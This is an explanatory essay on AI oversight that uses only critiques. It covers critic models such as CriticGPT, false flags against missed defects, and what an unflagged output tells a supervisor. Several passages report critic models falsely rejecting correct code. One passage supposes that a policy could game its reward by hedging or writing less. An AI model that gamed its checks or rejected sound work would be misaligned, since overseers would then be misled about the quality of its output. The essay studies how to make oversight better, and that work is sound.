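# Critique-Only Oversight of AI Outputs, and Whether Marking What Is Correct Would Improve It

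## What critique-only oversight is and what is being asked

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. They use the judgments to decide whether a system is fit for use and to train it. A standard way to improve a language model is to collect ratings of its answers and train it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. An *output* is anything the system produces that someone must judge, such as an answer, a program or a proof. The *supervisor* is the person who decides how good the output is, or a model standing in for that person.

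AI outputs become harder to judge as the systems improve. Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping supervision reliable when the work exceeds the supervisor's ability to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most methods in the field ultimately aim to help a judge find errors. Some of these methods use *critique-only oversight*, meaning they give the supervisor a record of only the defects in an output. The question is whether such a record gives a biased picture of the output, and whether also marking what is correct would fix that bias.

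People need help checking AI outputs even on small tasks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid online raters, who could use the web, to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini language model. The average rater was right 75.1% of the time, and the researchers' own AI fact-checker was right 87.7%. In software, volume is also a problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day by October 2025.

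A *critique* is a written comment that points to a defect in an output, and a *critic model* is a language model trained or prompted to write critiques, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, which critiques program code. In an early and influential experiment with such a model, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers, people hired to evaluate text, to list the faults in summaries, and gave some of them eight model-written critiques to draw on. Labelers without critiques found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Those with critiques found fault with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

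Each defect that a critique reports is a *flag*. A *false flag* reports a defect that does not exist, and a *missed defect* is a real one that no flag reports. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a paper on video captions, requires a critique to be accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that it contains no false flags, misses no defects and explains how to fix the defects it reports. A critique can meet all three requirements without mentioning what the output got right.

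### A program with two defects

Suppose a teacher asks a model for a small function. It should take a student's test scores, where `None` stands for a test the student did not sit, throw out the lowest score and return the average of the others to one decimal place. If there are fewer than two scores, it should return `None`. The model writes:

```python
1  def course_average(scores):
2      taken = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
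3      if len(taken) < 2:
4          return None
5      taken.sort()
6      kept = taken[:-1]
7      return round(sum(kept) / len(scores), 1)
```

For the scores 90, `None`, 60 and 80, the function returns 35.0, but the right answer is 85.0. Here are two records of the same review.

| Line | Defect flags only | Positive annotations added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | Correct: removes missed tests but keeps a genuine score of zero |
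| 3–4 | | Correct: returns `None` when there are fewer than two scores |
| 5 | | Correct: sorts the new list from line 2, so the teacher's own list keeps its order |
| 6 | Defect: the list runs from low to high, so this drops the highest score | Same flag |
| 7 | Defect: divides by the number of all tests instead of the number of scores kept | Same flag |

A programmer needs only the two flags to repair the function, but the teacher also needs to know about lines 2 to 5 to decide whether to trust the repaired function. The middle column is blank for those lines. A critic could also make errors on this program. It could raise a false flag, such as "Line 5 scrambles the teacher's list." It could also report line 6 and overlook line 7, in which case the repaired function would return 42.5, which is still wrong.

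A *positive annotation* is a mark stating that a specific part of an output was checked and found correct, ideally with the reason, as in the right-hand column. It is easily confused with two things education researchers study, praise and confirmation. *Praise*, such as "nice, readable code", is approval that carries little or no information about the task. *Confirmation*, such as "line 2 is correct", tells a learner that a specific answer or step is right. 
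These researchers use *corrective feedback* to mean information on whether and how a response is wrong, often with the right answer. John Hattie and Helen Timperley's model of feedback separates comments on the learner from comments on the task. Most of the experiments on adding confirmation to correction involve students, and they often report an *effect size*, the difference between group averages divided by the spread of scores, which lets readers compare studies that used different tests.

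Current products fall somewhere in between. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, reviews proposed code changes, and GitHub's documentation long stated that it would only comment and never approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready for approval, although by default Copilot cannot approve it. This assessment is a verdict and so more than praise, but it applies to the whole change and doesn't mark any particular line as correct. The people writing training examples for *Shepherd* (2023), an early critic model, were already instructed to state explicitly when an answer had no errors.

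### Three receivers of the record

The charge that a record of faults "systematically misleads" is hard to assess without asking whom or what it misleads. The supervisor reads the record and forms a judgment. The critic model learns what to report by training on examples of such records. The model whose outputs are under review changes when someone trains it on the result.

"Systematically" matters for all of them. If a supervisor rates some programs too high and others too low, with no pattern, the errors average out over many ratings. Saunders and colleagues make this point about training labels. They argue that errors from occasional carelessness do no lasting harm given enough data, but that the same isn't true of errors people make because an output consistently misleads them.

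**The supervisor** is misled if the record leaves them with beliefs that are wrong in a predictable direction. Two complaints and no credit could make a nearly sound program look hopeless, or a lack of complaints could make a program look proven. The second case is partly a failure of *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a judge is and how often that judge is right. A shift in judgment is not necessarily a bias, though. In the summary experiment, the lower ratings from assisted labelers would be biased only if the summaries deserved better. The researchers had no independent measure of what the summaries deserved, but they did have a partial check, because some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead. Assistance raised the share of labelers who found the flaw from 27% to 45%, while the share of critiques that were valid barely changed (73% without help,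 71% with it), so a good part of the lower ratings was probably justified.

Correct flags can still draw a reader's attention toward less serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more low-severity problems but no more of the severe ones.

**The critic model** goes wrong in the relevant sense if its errors are lopsided, with far too many false flags or far too many missed defects. Small changes can cause this imbalance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested a model as a judge of reasoning. Instructing it to look specifically for missing premises helped it catch 11 percentage points more of them, but also raised the rate of false flags on sound reasoning from 20% to 50%. The imbalance may also be deliberate. Trębacz and colleagues argued that developers abandon noisy tools,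 so they accepted that OpenAI's reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, a choice that misleads only readers who don't know about it.

**The policy** is the model in training. The word comes from reinforcement learning and treats the model as a probability distribution over outputs: ask for the grading function a thousand times and the policy will write many versions, some far more often than others. Training samples some of these, attaches a number called the *reward* to each, and adjusts the model so that versions with high rewards come up more often and versions with low rewards less often. Under this kind of training the policy never reads the critique. Only the number reaches it, so the critique matters only insofar as it changes which outputs score higher. (Other methods do have a model read a critique and revise its output.)

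For the policy, then, "misleads" means that the rewards push training the wrong way. If every flag lowers the reward and correct lines add nothing, a policy might raise its reward by writing less, or by hedging until a critic can find little to object to. This is an argument from incentives that nobody has measured in that form, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code generator that over-optimises for its training checks may produce "overly cautious or stylised" work. They also want opposite settings for different receivers, because an automated check inside training can tolerate false alarms and a reviewer that addresses people cannot. A flaw in the record that matters for one receiver may therefore be harmless for another.

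### The hypothesis, and the case for and against it

The hypothesis is that critique-only oversight misleads supervisors, critic models and policies in a predictable direction, and that positive annotations would correct this. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because positive annotations can also be wrong.

The best reason to believe the first claim is that silence is ambiguous. A blank beside line 2 could mean that the critic checked the line and found it correct, never looked at it, looked and missed a defect, or noticed something it judged too minor to report. Such a critic is at best a *one-sided check*, meaning that its rejections are reliable but its acceptances show only that it found no fault. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, and stays silent on the rest, including cases where a possible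 defect seemed too uncertain to report. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. One developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) expected reviewers to reason that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers often worried that over-reliance on AI makes review shallower. These are worries, which are weaker evidence than a count of bad decisions.

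Some proposals include a rule that a lack of criticism counts as approval. Saunders and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a person judges an answer good if and only if its critique is unhelpful. When they approximated this scheme with model scores, it was less reliable at picking honest summaries over misleading ones than a model that predicted whether a summary had flaws.

One point against the hypothesis is that defects are what a supervisor must act on, and three correct pieces of code do not offset the 35.0. Flags are also easier to verify. Anyone can look at line 6 and see which end of the list it drops, but to confirm that line 5 is correct, a reader must rule out everything that could be wrong with it. Oversight methods in which two models debate before a judge rely on the same asymmetry. Recchia and colleagues explain that these methods assume flaws in false statements may be easier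 to point out than true statements are to verify. There is also some evidence from prompting. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) cites pilot work suggesting that asking a model to find errors in a scientific paper could work better than asking for a general review.

A reviewer can easily approve work without checking it. Programmers abbreviate approval as LGTM ("looks good to me"), and *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of changes that pass without scrutiny, with an LGTM rate of 18% and a comment-free rate of 64.7%. Models also lean towards approval. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were cases of accepting a wrong answer. If a critic wrote "correct" beside every line out of habit, its record would look much like that of a critic that had checked each one,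 so the mark would leave the same doubt as a blank about whether the line had been checked.

### Whether anyone has tested it

No published experiment appears to have given two groups of supervisors the same outputs and the same flags, and added positive annotations for only one group. Saunders and colleagues state that they did not compare critiques with any other form of assistance. Recchia and colleagues argue for datasets that contain expert-verified correct solutions alongside flawed ones, but they want them for evaluating oversight methods and do not claim that critiques alone distort judgment. Only a few related experiments exist.

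The closest match in form is one of the displays that Jain and colleagues tested on 280 sentences for which their fact-checker had low confidence. It split each sentence into claims and marked each claim accurate or inaccurate, with reasons and evidence, so it combined flags with positive annotations. When the fact-checker's overall verdict was right, this display raised raters' accuracy from about 71% to 86%. When the verdict was wrong, raters did significantly worse than with no help, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. Showing search results and quoted evidence without any verdicts worked better, raising overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These results are discouraging for annotations given as verdicts and somewhat more encouraging for annotations that show their evidence, but no group in the study saw the flags alone.

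Other researchers have shown people arguments on both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 participants answer hard two-choice questions with a model that was right three times out of four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each answer. These participants were more accurate when the model was wrong, but they showed no reliable gain overall, and their probability estimates were worse (Brier scores of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar tradeoff in fact-checking. Showing supporting and refuting arguments side by side helped when a one-sided explanation would have been wrong, but cut accuracy from 87% to 73% when it would have been right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) offers weak evidence, from four reviewers and one paper,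 that balanced critiques may also make ratings more alike. The reviewers worked from one AI critique listing both strengths and weaknesses, and their ratings lay closer together than the original reviewers' 3, 6, 6 and 8, possibly because the shared critique anchored them toward the borderline.

The most encouraging result comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Participants judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics entrance-exam problems, most of which they could not solve themselves. Half of the answers were correct.

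| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Only the two-sided version made people both more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. The groups were small, at 25 people with eight problems each, so the standard error on a difference in overall accuracy is around five points, and the 6.6-point gain over the bare answer could be luck. The study also can't show whether adding supporting arguments to criticism helps, because no group saw only the arguments against. The two-sided group saw criticism that the arguments-for group didn't, and its rate of accepting wrong answers was 11 points lower, so the criticism may account for most of the two-sided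 version's benefit.

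## How critique models are trained, and why they flag too much or too little

A critic model can flag correct work or miss real defects. *Precision* is the share of its flags that report real defects, and *recall* is the share of real defects that it flags. Suppose a critic reads the grading function, correctly flags line 6, falsely flags line 5 and overlooks line 7. Its precision and recall are both one half. It could reach perfect recall by flagging every line, and high precision by flagging only near-certain defects. When a critic judges a whole output, the corresponding errors are *false rejection* of correct outputs and *false acceptance* of flawed ones.

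### Learning to criticise by imitation

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation. People wrote summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, and a model learned to produce similar ones. People then wrote critiques of that model's summaries, and the next model learned to write both summaries and critiques. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game. Labelers who could draw on model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model's critiques.

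The critique task had no option for "nothing is wrong". The researchers write that they "force" the model to criticise an answer even if it is perfect. A separate yes-or-no question, which they call critiqueability, covers whether the answer contains any flaws in the first place. Instead of taking the model's one-word reply, they read off the probability it gave to each word and computed

score = Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)).

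If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the score is 0.75. A similar helpfulness score estimates whether a finished critique is valid and useful. So the 2022 system could indicate that an answer was sound, but only with a number separate from the critique, and a supervisor who read just the critique of a perfect summary would find a complaint.

The training examples were divided in the same way. For some experiments, the researchers used artificial tasks, such as adding two six-digit numbers, where a program can check every answer. They gave the model 100,000 examples of the yes-or-no question, half of them about wrong answers, and 50,000 examples of critiques, all of them about wrong answers. They had reason to leave correct answers out of the critique examples, since a correct sum has no wrong digit to point to, but the model therefore learned to write critiques only from answers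 that contained an error.

Missed defects had a different cause. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well their critiques could show the difference. They found no clear sign that critiques caught up as models grew, and they infer that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques. A model's yes-or-no score for an answer can therefore reflect a flaw that none of its critiques mentions.

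### CriticGPT and its answer key

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT on programming requests like those people send to ChatGPT. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, a step the researchers call tampering, and then described each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

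Each contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one compiled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all clear and severe problems, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers fitted a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict human ratings, to the overall rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, which is the policy at this stage, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

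Because the inserted bugs are known, contractors can easily see which critiques found them. Otherwise, a contractor may struggle to judge whether a confident claim about an obscure software library is true, and may not notice what a critique has left out.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. Human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. But the models invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than the humans did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, though the researchers still call the rate "quite high".

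### The price of a longer critique

Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a spurious one. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real bugs.

Reinforcement learning pushed CriticGPT toward caution. On natural errors, the trained critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT with a simple prompt, partly because it made fewer and safer claims. To recover the lost coverage, the researchers added a search procedure, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, which runs each time the critic reviews a program. A CriticGPT critique is a series of passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. The search makes the model start a quotation and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two continuations with the best reward-model scores, makes the model start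 another quotation after each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds it has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a number the researchers choose.

The same trained model can flag more or less depending on λ, which is set after training. Suppose one critique has two flags and a score of 1.0, and another has five flags and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the longer one does, by 1.9 to 1.6. The settings in the paper gave between two and five quoted passages on average.

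McAleese and colleagues say they don't know the best setting. To find it, they would have to collect ratings with each version of the critic, train a separate system on each set and compare the results, which they judged too expensive. When contractors deleted or changed comments in CriticGPT's drafts, the resulting critiques had fewer invented bugs than the model alone produced at a similar level of coverage.

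The search can also never select an empty critique, even when the program is flawless, because all 28 candidates begin with a quotation that needs a comment.

### Whether correct examples would help

There is a simple argument for training critics on plenty of correct work. A critic that estimates the chance of a defect learns, among other things, how common defects are in its training data. In terms of odds,

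odds of a defect = strength of the evidence × (share flawed / share correct).

If half of the training items are flawed, the last factor is 1. If only one item in ten is flawed once the critic is in use, the factor should be 1/9, so a critic that still uses 1 will overstate the odds of a defect ninefold. When the evidence points neither way, it will report a 50% chance of a defect instead of the correct 10%. This is a derivation, and it applies better to a critic that outputs probabilities than to CriticGPT, which learned from rankings of critiques.

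The large majority of CriticGPT's training data was tampered code, so on this argument it should flag too much. One experiment appears to conflict with this argument. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code, the critics did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs, as graded by GPT-4 rather than people. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse.

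This result isn't evidence against correct examples, because "unmodified" means only that no contractor had tampered with the code. Some of it was presumably right and some contained mistakes that nobody had identified, so the experiment removed the reference answers without adding any programs that people had verified as correct. The paper's two main test sets don't provide that evidence either, because every program in them has a known bug. They measure how often CriticGPT invents a problem alongside a real one, but not how often it would object to a clean program. In a separate run on answers that raters had called "flawless", people rechecked only those the critic had flagged.

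### A critic that marks correct steps and misses wrong answers

More direct evidence comes from a model trained to mark correct work as well as errors. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems and assess each step of its own reasoning. After every step, the model writes a short justification and a mark, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, so each step it judges correct gets a positive annotation with a reason.

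The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 solutions that GPT-5 had annotated in this way. They then used reinforcement learning in two versions. One rewarded only right answers and proper formatting, and the other also rewarded accurate critiques. The figures below are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
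|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% | 94.3% | 31.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 95.7% | 21.2% | 93.9% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 89.8% | 42.6% | 85.1% | 57.3% |

The two answer columns are based on known solutions, while the two step columns come from the judgments of another model, GPT-5-mini, because no human labels existed. The answer figures in the first row are also less reliable than those in the other rows, because only 54% of the imitation-trained model's attempts ended in a usable mark, compared with about 80% for the other two versions.

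After imitation, the model rejected 4% of its final answers, although about 29% were wrong. Xu and colleagues call this a "strong positive bias" but do not test its cause. A likely cause is that most steps in such solutions are correct (about four in five in the test data), so a model that imitates the marks will usually be right if it marks a step correct. Human checkers can be lenient too. One of the datasets that Recchia and colleagues assembled consists of medical questions chosen because they were hard for a language model. In that dataset, a single clinician accepted 92% of the model's correct answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones.

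The critique reward is simple. The model earns 1 if its mark on the final answer agrees with the known solution and 0 if it doesn't, and this reward adjusts only the words of the critiques, leaving the reasoning alone. Correct acceptances and correct rejections earn the same. The reward doubled the share of wrong answers caught, from 21.2% to 42.6%, and brought the share of answers rejected to 21%, still far below the 38.5% that were wrong. (That last share is higher than after imitation because more of the model's attempts ended in a usable mark and so counted.)

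The final model still rejected fewer answers than were wrong on all five sets of problems. The gap was widest on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, where it rejected 18.2% of its answers although 69.0% were wrong. On individual steps, the same model, with the same training and format, erred in both directions. By GPT-5-mini's labels, it flagged too many of its steps on the AIME 2024 competition problems (24%, when 19% were wrong) and too few on Minerva (16%, when 21% were wrong).

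The extra flags on individual steps were also less reliable than the table suggests. Based on the counts Xu and colleagues report, 59% of the imitation-trained model's step flags were right, and this fell to 49% with the critique reward. The measured accuracy also depends on which model judges the steps. On the AIME problems, GPT-5-mini called 19.2% of steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, called 10.1% wrong. If Opus's labels are correct, only about 27% of the critic's step flags on those problems were right.

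So a critic that could mark answers as either correct or incorrect was still heavily biased toward one verdict, and a reward that penalized it for accepting wrong answers shifted that bias.

### False flags on correct code

Models that critique computer code, by contrast, tend to flag too much. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed five models short Python programs and asked whether each met a written requirement. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected an average of 41.9% of the programs labelled correct. When also asked to explain a rejection and supply a fix, they rejected 60.7%. The increase was largest for GPT-4o, whose false rejection rate on one set of problems rose from 26.2% to 73.2%.

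In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a problem in the original labels. For the largest group of programs, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program passed if it loaded. That group also contained 533 pairs of programs built on only 91 distinct tasks, so one bad label could count against a model several times. Farrag replaced the tests with stronger ones and later looked for inputs that would break programs the models had rejected.

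| Programs labelled correct but rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original models and labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after also settling disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

False rejections fell by about two thirds between the first row and the second, where the models changed but the labels did not. Most of the remaining fall comes from correcting the labels. In the systematic check of rejected programs, Farrag found 39 more that were defective, and in 29 of these cases a model had named the actual defect. The benchmark had been counting those correct flags as false. The last row probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because Farrag searched hardest for defects in programs that models had already rejected.

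This also casts doubt on the original explanation of the false flags. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' reasons for rejecting "correct" programs and classed 48.2% as unfounded claims of faulty logic and 14.1% as requirements the models had made up, but some of the claims classed as unfounded may have been true.

The prompt's effect remained after every correction but became small. Asking for explanations and fixes raised false rejections by 5.4 percentage points on the labels from the stronger tests and by 2.2 points on the settled labels. It barely changed the share of buggy programs that were accepted (1.0% against 0.8%). The choice of model mattered more. With the verdict-only prompt and the labels from the stronger tests, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Farrag also cites a test in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and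 59% of correct hardware designs, although all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs.

Even if a critic rarely rejects correct work, many of its rejections can be wrong when most of the work is correct. If 10 of 100 programs have bugs, a critic that also explains and fixes would, at Farrag's lowest rates, reject nearly all 10 buggy programs and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections would be wrong. Acting on those mistakes can do damage, since 29% of the fixes that models proposed for programs with no known defect failed the tests or did not run.

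Farrag also showed the models the results of running the examples in the requirement, as some evidence that a program worked. False rejections fell by 1.5 points, but by only 0.4 points on the settled labels, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can reject a flawed output and still raise a false flag by reporting a defect the output doesn't have. The reward that Xu and colleagues used doesn't penalize this, because it depends only on the final mark. A model that rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary error in step 3 gets the same reward as one that finds the real error in step 7.

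Recchia and colleagues asked models whether a worked solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was, and measured the two abilities separately. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but it was much worse at naming the error. The gap between detecting and naming errors has nearly closed for easy cases. In Farrag's study, model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations behind correct rejections identified the planted bug, though the programs were short and most had a single deliberate fault.

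The problem is harder in long proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that both writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its developers trained a verifier to find issues in proofs and added what they call meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported issues exist. They credit this check with largely reducing "hallucinated issues". Unlike a reward for the verdict alone, it penalizes the verifier for inventing a flaw even when the proof is wrong.

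Checking each reported issue is usually easier than checking the whole output. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematics benchmark on this difference in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Models write problems for one another, then either criticise the answers or accept them without comment. Other models decide whether each criticism holds, and people step in when those models disagree. Depending on the model, critics agreed with GPT-5.4, used as the reference, 88% to 96% of the time, while 16% to 99% of the models' own answers were correct. Agreement with another model is weaker evidence than agreement with a proof checker, but it suggests that even models that solve problems badly can criticise fairly well.

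The benchmark's scoring rule also creates an incentive to add doubtful claims, because a critique wins if at least one of its claims identifies a real and substantial error, and the others aren't penalized. Marro and colleagues therefore allowed for rejecting critiques with too many claims, although no model produced such a critique.

### How much a deployed reviewer should flag

Outside the laboratory, someone has to decide how sure a critic must be before it speaks. Suppose a possible defect is real with probability *p*, a real flag is worth *B* to the reader, and a false one costs *C* in wasted time and lost trust. Raising the flag pays on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

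*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a false alarm counts against the critic as much as a real catch counts for it, the critic should flag only what is more likely than not to be a defect. If a catch counts nine times as much as a false alarm, it should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being a defect. Two well-designed critics that weigh catches and false alarms differently can therefore flag very different things in the same program.

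OpenAI set a high bar for what its code reviewer flags, and the evidence it has released is consistent with that choice. Trębacz and colleagues report that the model reviews every internal code change and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a third-party summary of OpenAI's account, developers inside the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Both figures are evidence about precision but provide little information about recall, because a missed defect produces no comment for developers to respond to.

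Showing the critic more of the code can also reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer did significantly better when it had access to the whole code base than when it had only the changed lines. A critic given only line 5 of the grading function has no information that line 2 has already made a new list, so it may well warn that sorting will change the teacher's original list.

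### What the defect-only format contributes

The format does create one bias, because a critic that must always produce a defect will produce one even for a perfect output, as the forced critiques of 2022 did and CriticGPT's search does. The format also gives the critic no credit for correctly accepting something, unless its trainers score acceptances separately.

Most of the other imbalances have causes that would remain even if the critic also marked what was correct. CriticGPT was cautious before the search step largely because of its reward, and the length of its critiques after that step depended largely on the value of λ. The model that Xu and colleagues trained was lenient even in a two-sided format, probably because of the mix of examples it was trained on. Much of the apparent harshness of code reviewers came from bad labels, and much of the rest varies from model to model.

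The closest thing to a test of the format itself comes from the prompts that Jin and Chen wrote and Farrag reused. Between the verdict-only prompt and the full one, an intermediate prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation of why the program did *or did not* meet the requirement. The full prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no. If writing only about defects were what made models harsh, the intermediate prompt should have left false rejections near the verdict-only level. In Farrag's results after the stronger tests, the false rejection rate was 10.6% with the verdict-only prompt, 14.0% with the intermediate one and 16.0% with the full one. The two-sided request accounts for most of the increase, and the last two points could be due to the one-sided wording or the request for a fix.

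Allowing a critic to report that it found no defect is enough to remove the part of its bias that comes from the format, even if it never marks a line as correct. The yes-or-no score of Saunders and colleagues already provided a way to report this.

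## What an unflagged output tells a supervisor

When a critic reports no defects, the supervisor still has to decide how much to trust that report, because a careful critic and a careless one can both find nothing wrong.

### The formula for silence

Let *w*, the *prior*, be the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. Let *h*, the detection rate, be the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags, and let *f*, the false-flag rate, be the share of correct outputs that it flags.

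An output can go unflagged in two ways. Either it is wrong and the critic missed it, which has probability *w*(1 − *h*), or it is correct and the critic raised no false flag, which has probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*). The chance that an unflagged output is wrong is the share of misses among all unflagged outputs:

P(wrong, given no flag) = *w*(1 − *h*) / [*w*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

The same result is simpler in odds:

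odds of being wrong after silence = odds before × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*).

The absence of a flag is evidence that an output is correct only if the critic's detection rate, *h*, is higher than its false-alarm rate, *f*. If a critic flags 60% of all outputs, right or wrong, the absence of a flag gives the supervisor no information about whether an output is correct. The miss rate, 1 − *h*, matters most. If *f* stays the same, raising detection from 90% to 99% cuts the odds that an unflagged output is wrong to a tenth of what they were.

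### Two checks with very different silences

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several automatic checks misjudged outputs from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. All the checks were one-sided, meaning that their rejections were far more reliable than their acceptances. The measurements were groundwork for a method that trains a model only on rejected outputs.

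When the model checked its own answers on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, it flagged 12.5% of the wrong ones, and 95.8% of its flags were right. Of the unflagged answers, 46.3% were wrong. The paper doesn't give the prior, but these figures imply that *w* was about 49.5% and *f* about 0.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 495 would be wrong. The model would flag 62 of those and 3 correct ones, leaving 433 wrong answers among 935 unflagged ones. The absence of a flag therefore lowered the estimated chance that an answer was wrong by only about three percentage points.

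The prompt was partly responsible, because it instructed the model to reject an answer only for a specific error that changed the result, and to pass anything ambiguous. But with the same prompt, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, rejected an even smaller share of its own wrong answers (8.8%).

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the check ran each program on the problem's public tests, about two per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed the full suite of about twelve. The public tests caught 91.3% of the wrong programs and by construction could not reject a correct one. The implied prior probability that a program was wrong is 75.0%, which agrees with the paper's separate finding that a single attempt by the model succeeded 25.04% of the time. Of 1,000 programs, about 750 would be wrong and the tests would catch 685, leaving about 65 wrong programs among 315 unflagged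 ones. The absence of a flag therefore lowered the estimated probability that a program was wrong from 75.0% to 20.7%.

The table gives the same calculation for all five checks. The priors are derived from the published error rates.

| Benchmark and check | Wrong before the check (derived) | Wrong outputs flagged | Wrong among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 75.0% | 91.3% | 20.7% |
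| LiveCodeBench (programming), public tests | 74.5% | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO (programming), public tests | 93.8% | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), format and value checks | 80.6% | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench, model checks itself | 49.5% | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The public tests on TACO caught nearly as large a share of wrong programs as those on CodeContests, yet most of the programs they passed were wrong, because so few of the programs tested were right. To interpret an unflagged output, a supervisor needs to know the base rate of correct outputs as well as the detection rate. The "correct" labels also reflect only an absence of failed tests, so a program labeled correct can still contain a defect that no test in the full suite reaches.

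### What happens when the reader guesses the detection rate

A supervisor who assumes that the check on the OlympiadBench answers catches 90% of errors would calculate a 9% chance that an unflagged answer is wrong, when the actual chance is 46.3%. One who assumes that the CodeContests tests catch only 12.5% of errors would calculate a 72% chance, when the actual chance is 20.7%. The absence of a flag is informative when *h* is high and the reader knows it. A defect-only record misleads a reader who doesn't know *h*, and their guess at *h* determines whether they trust unflagged outputs too much or too little.

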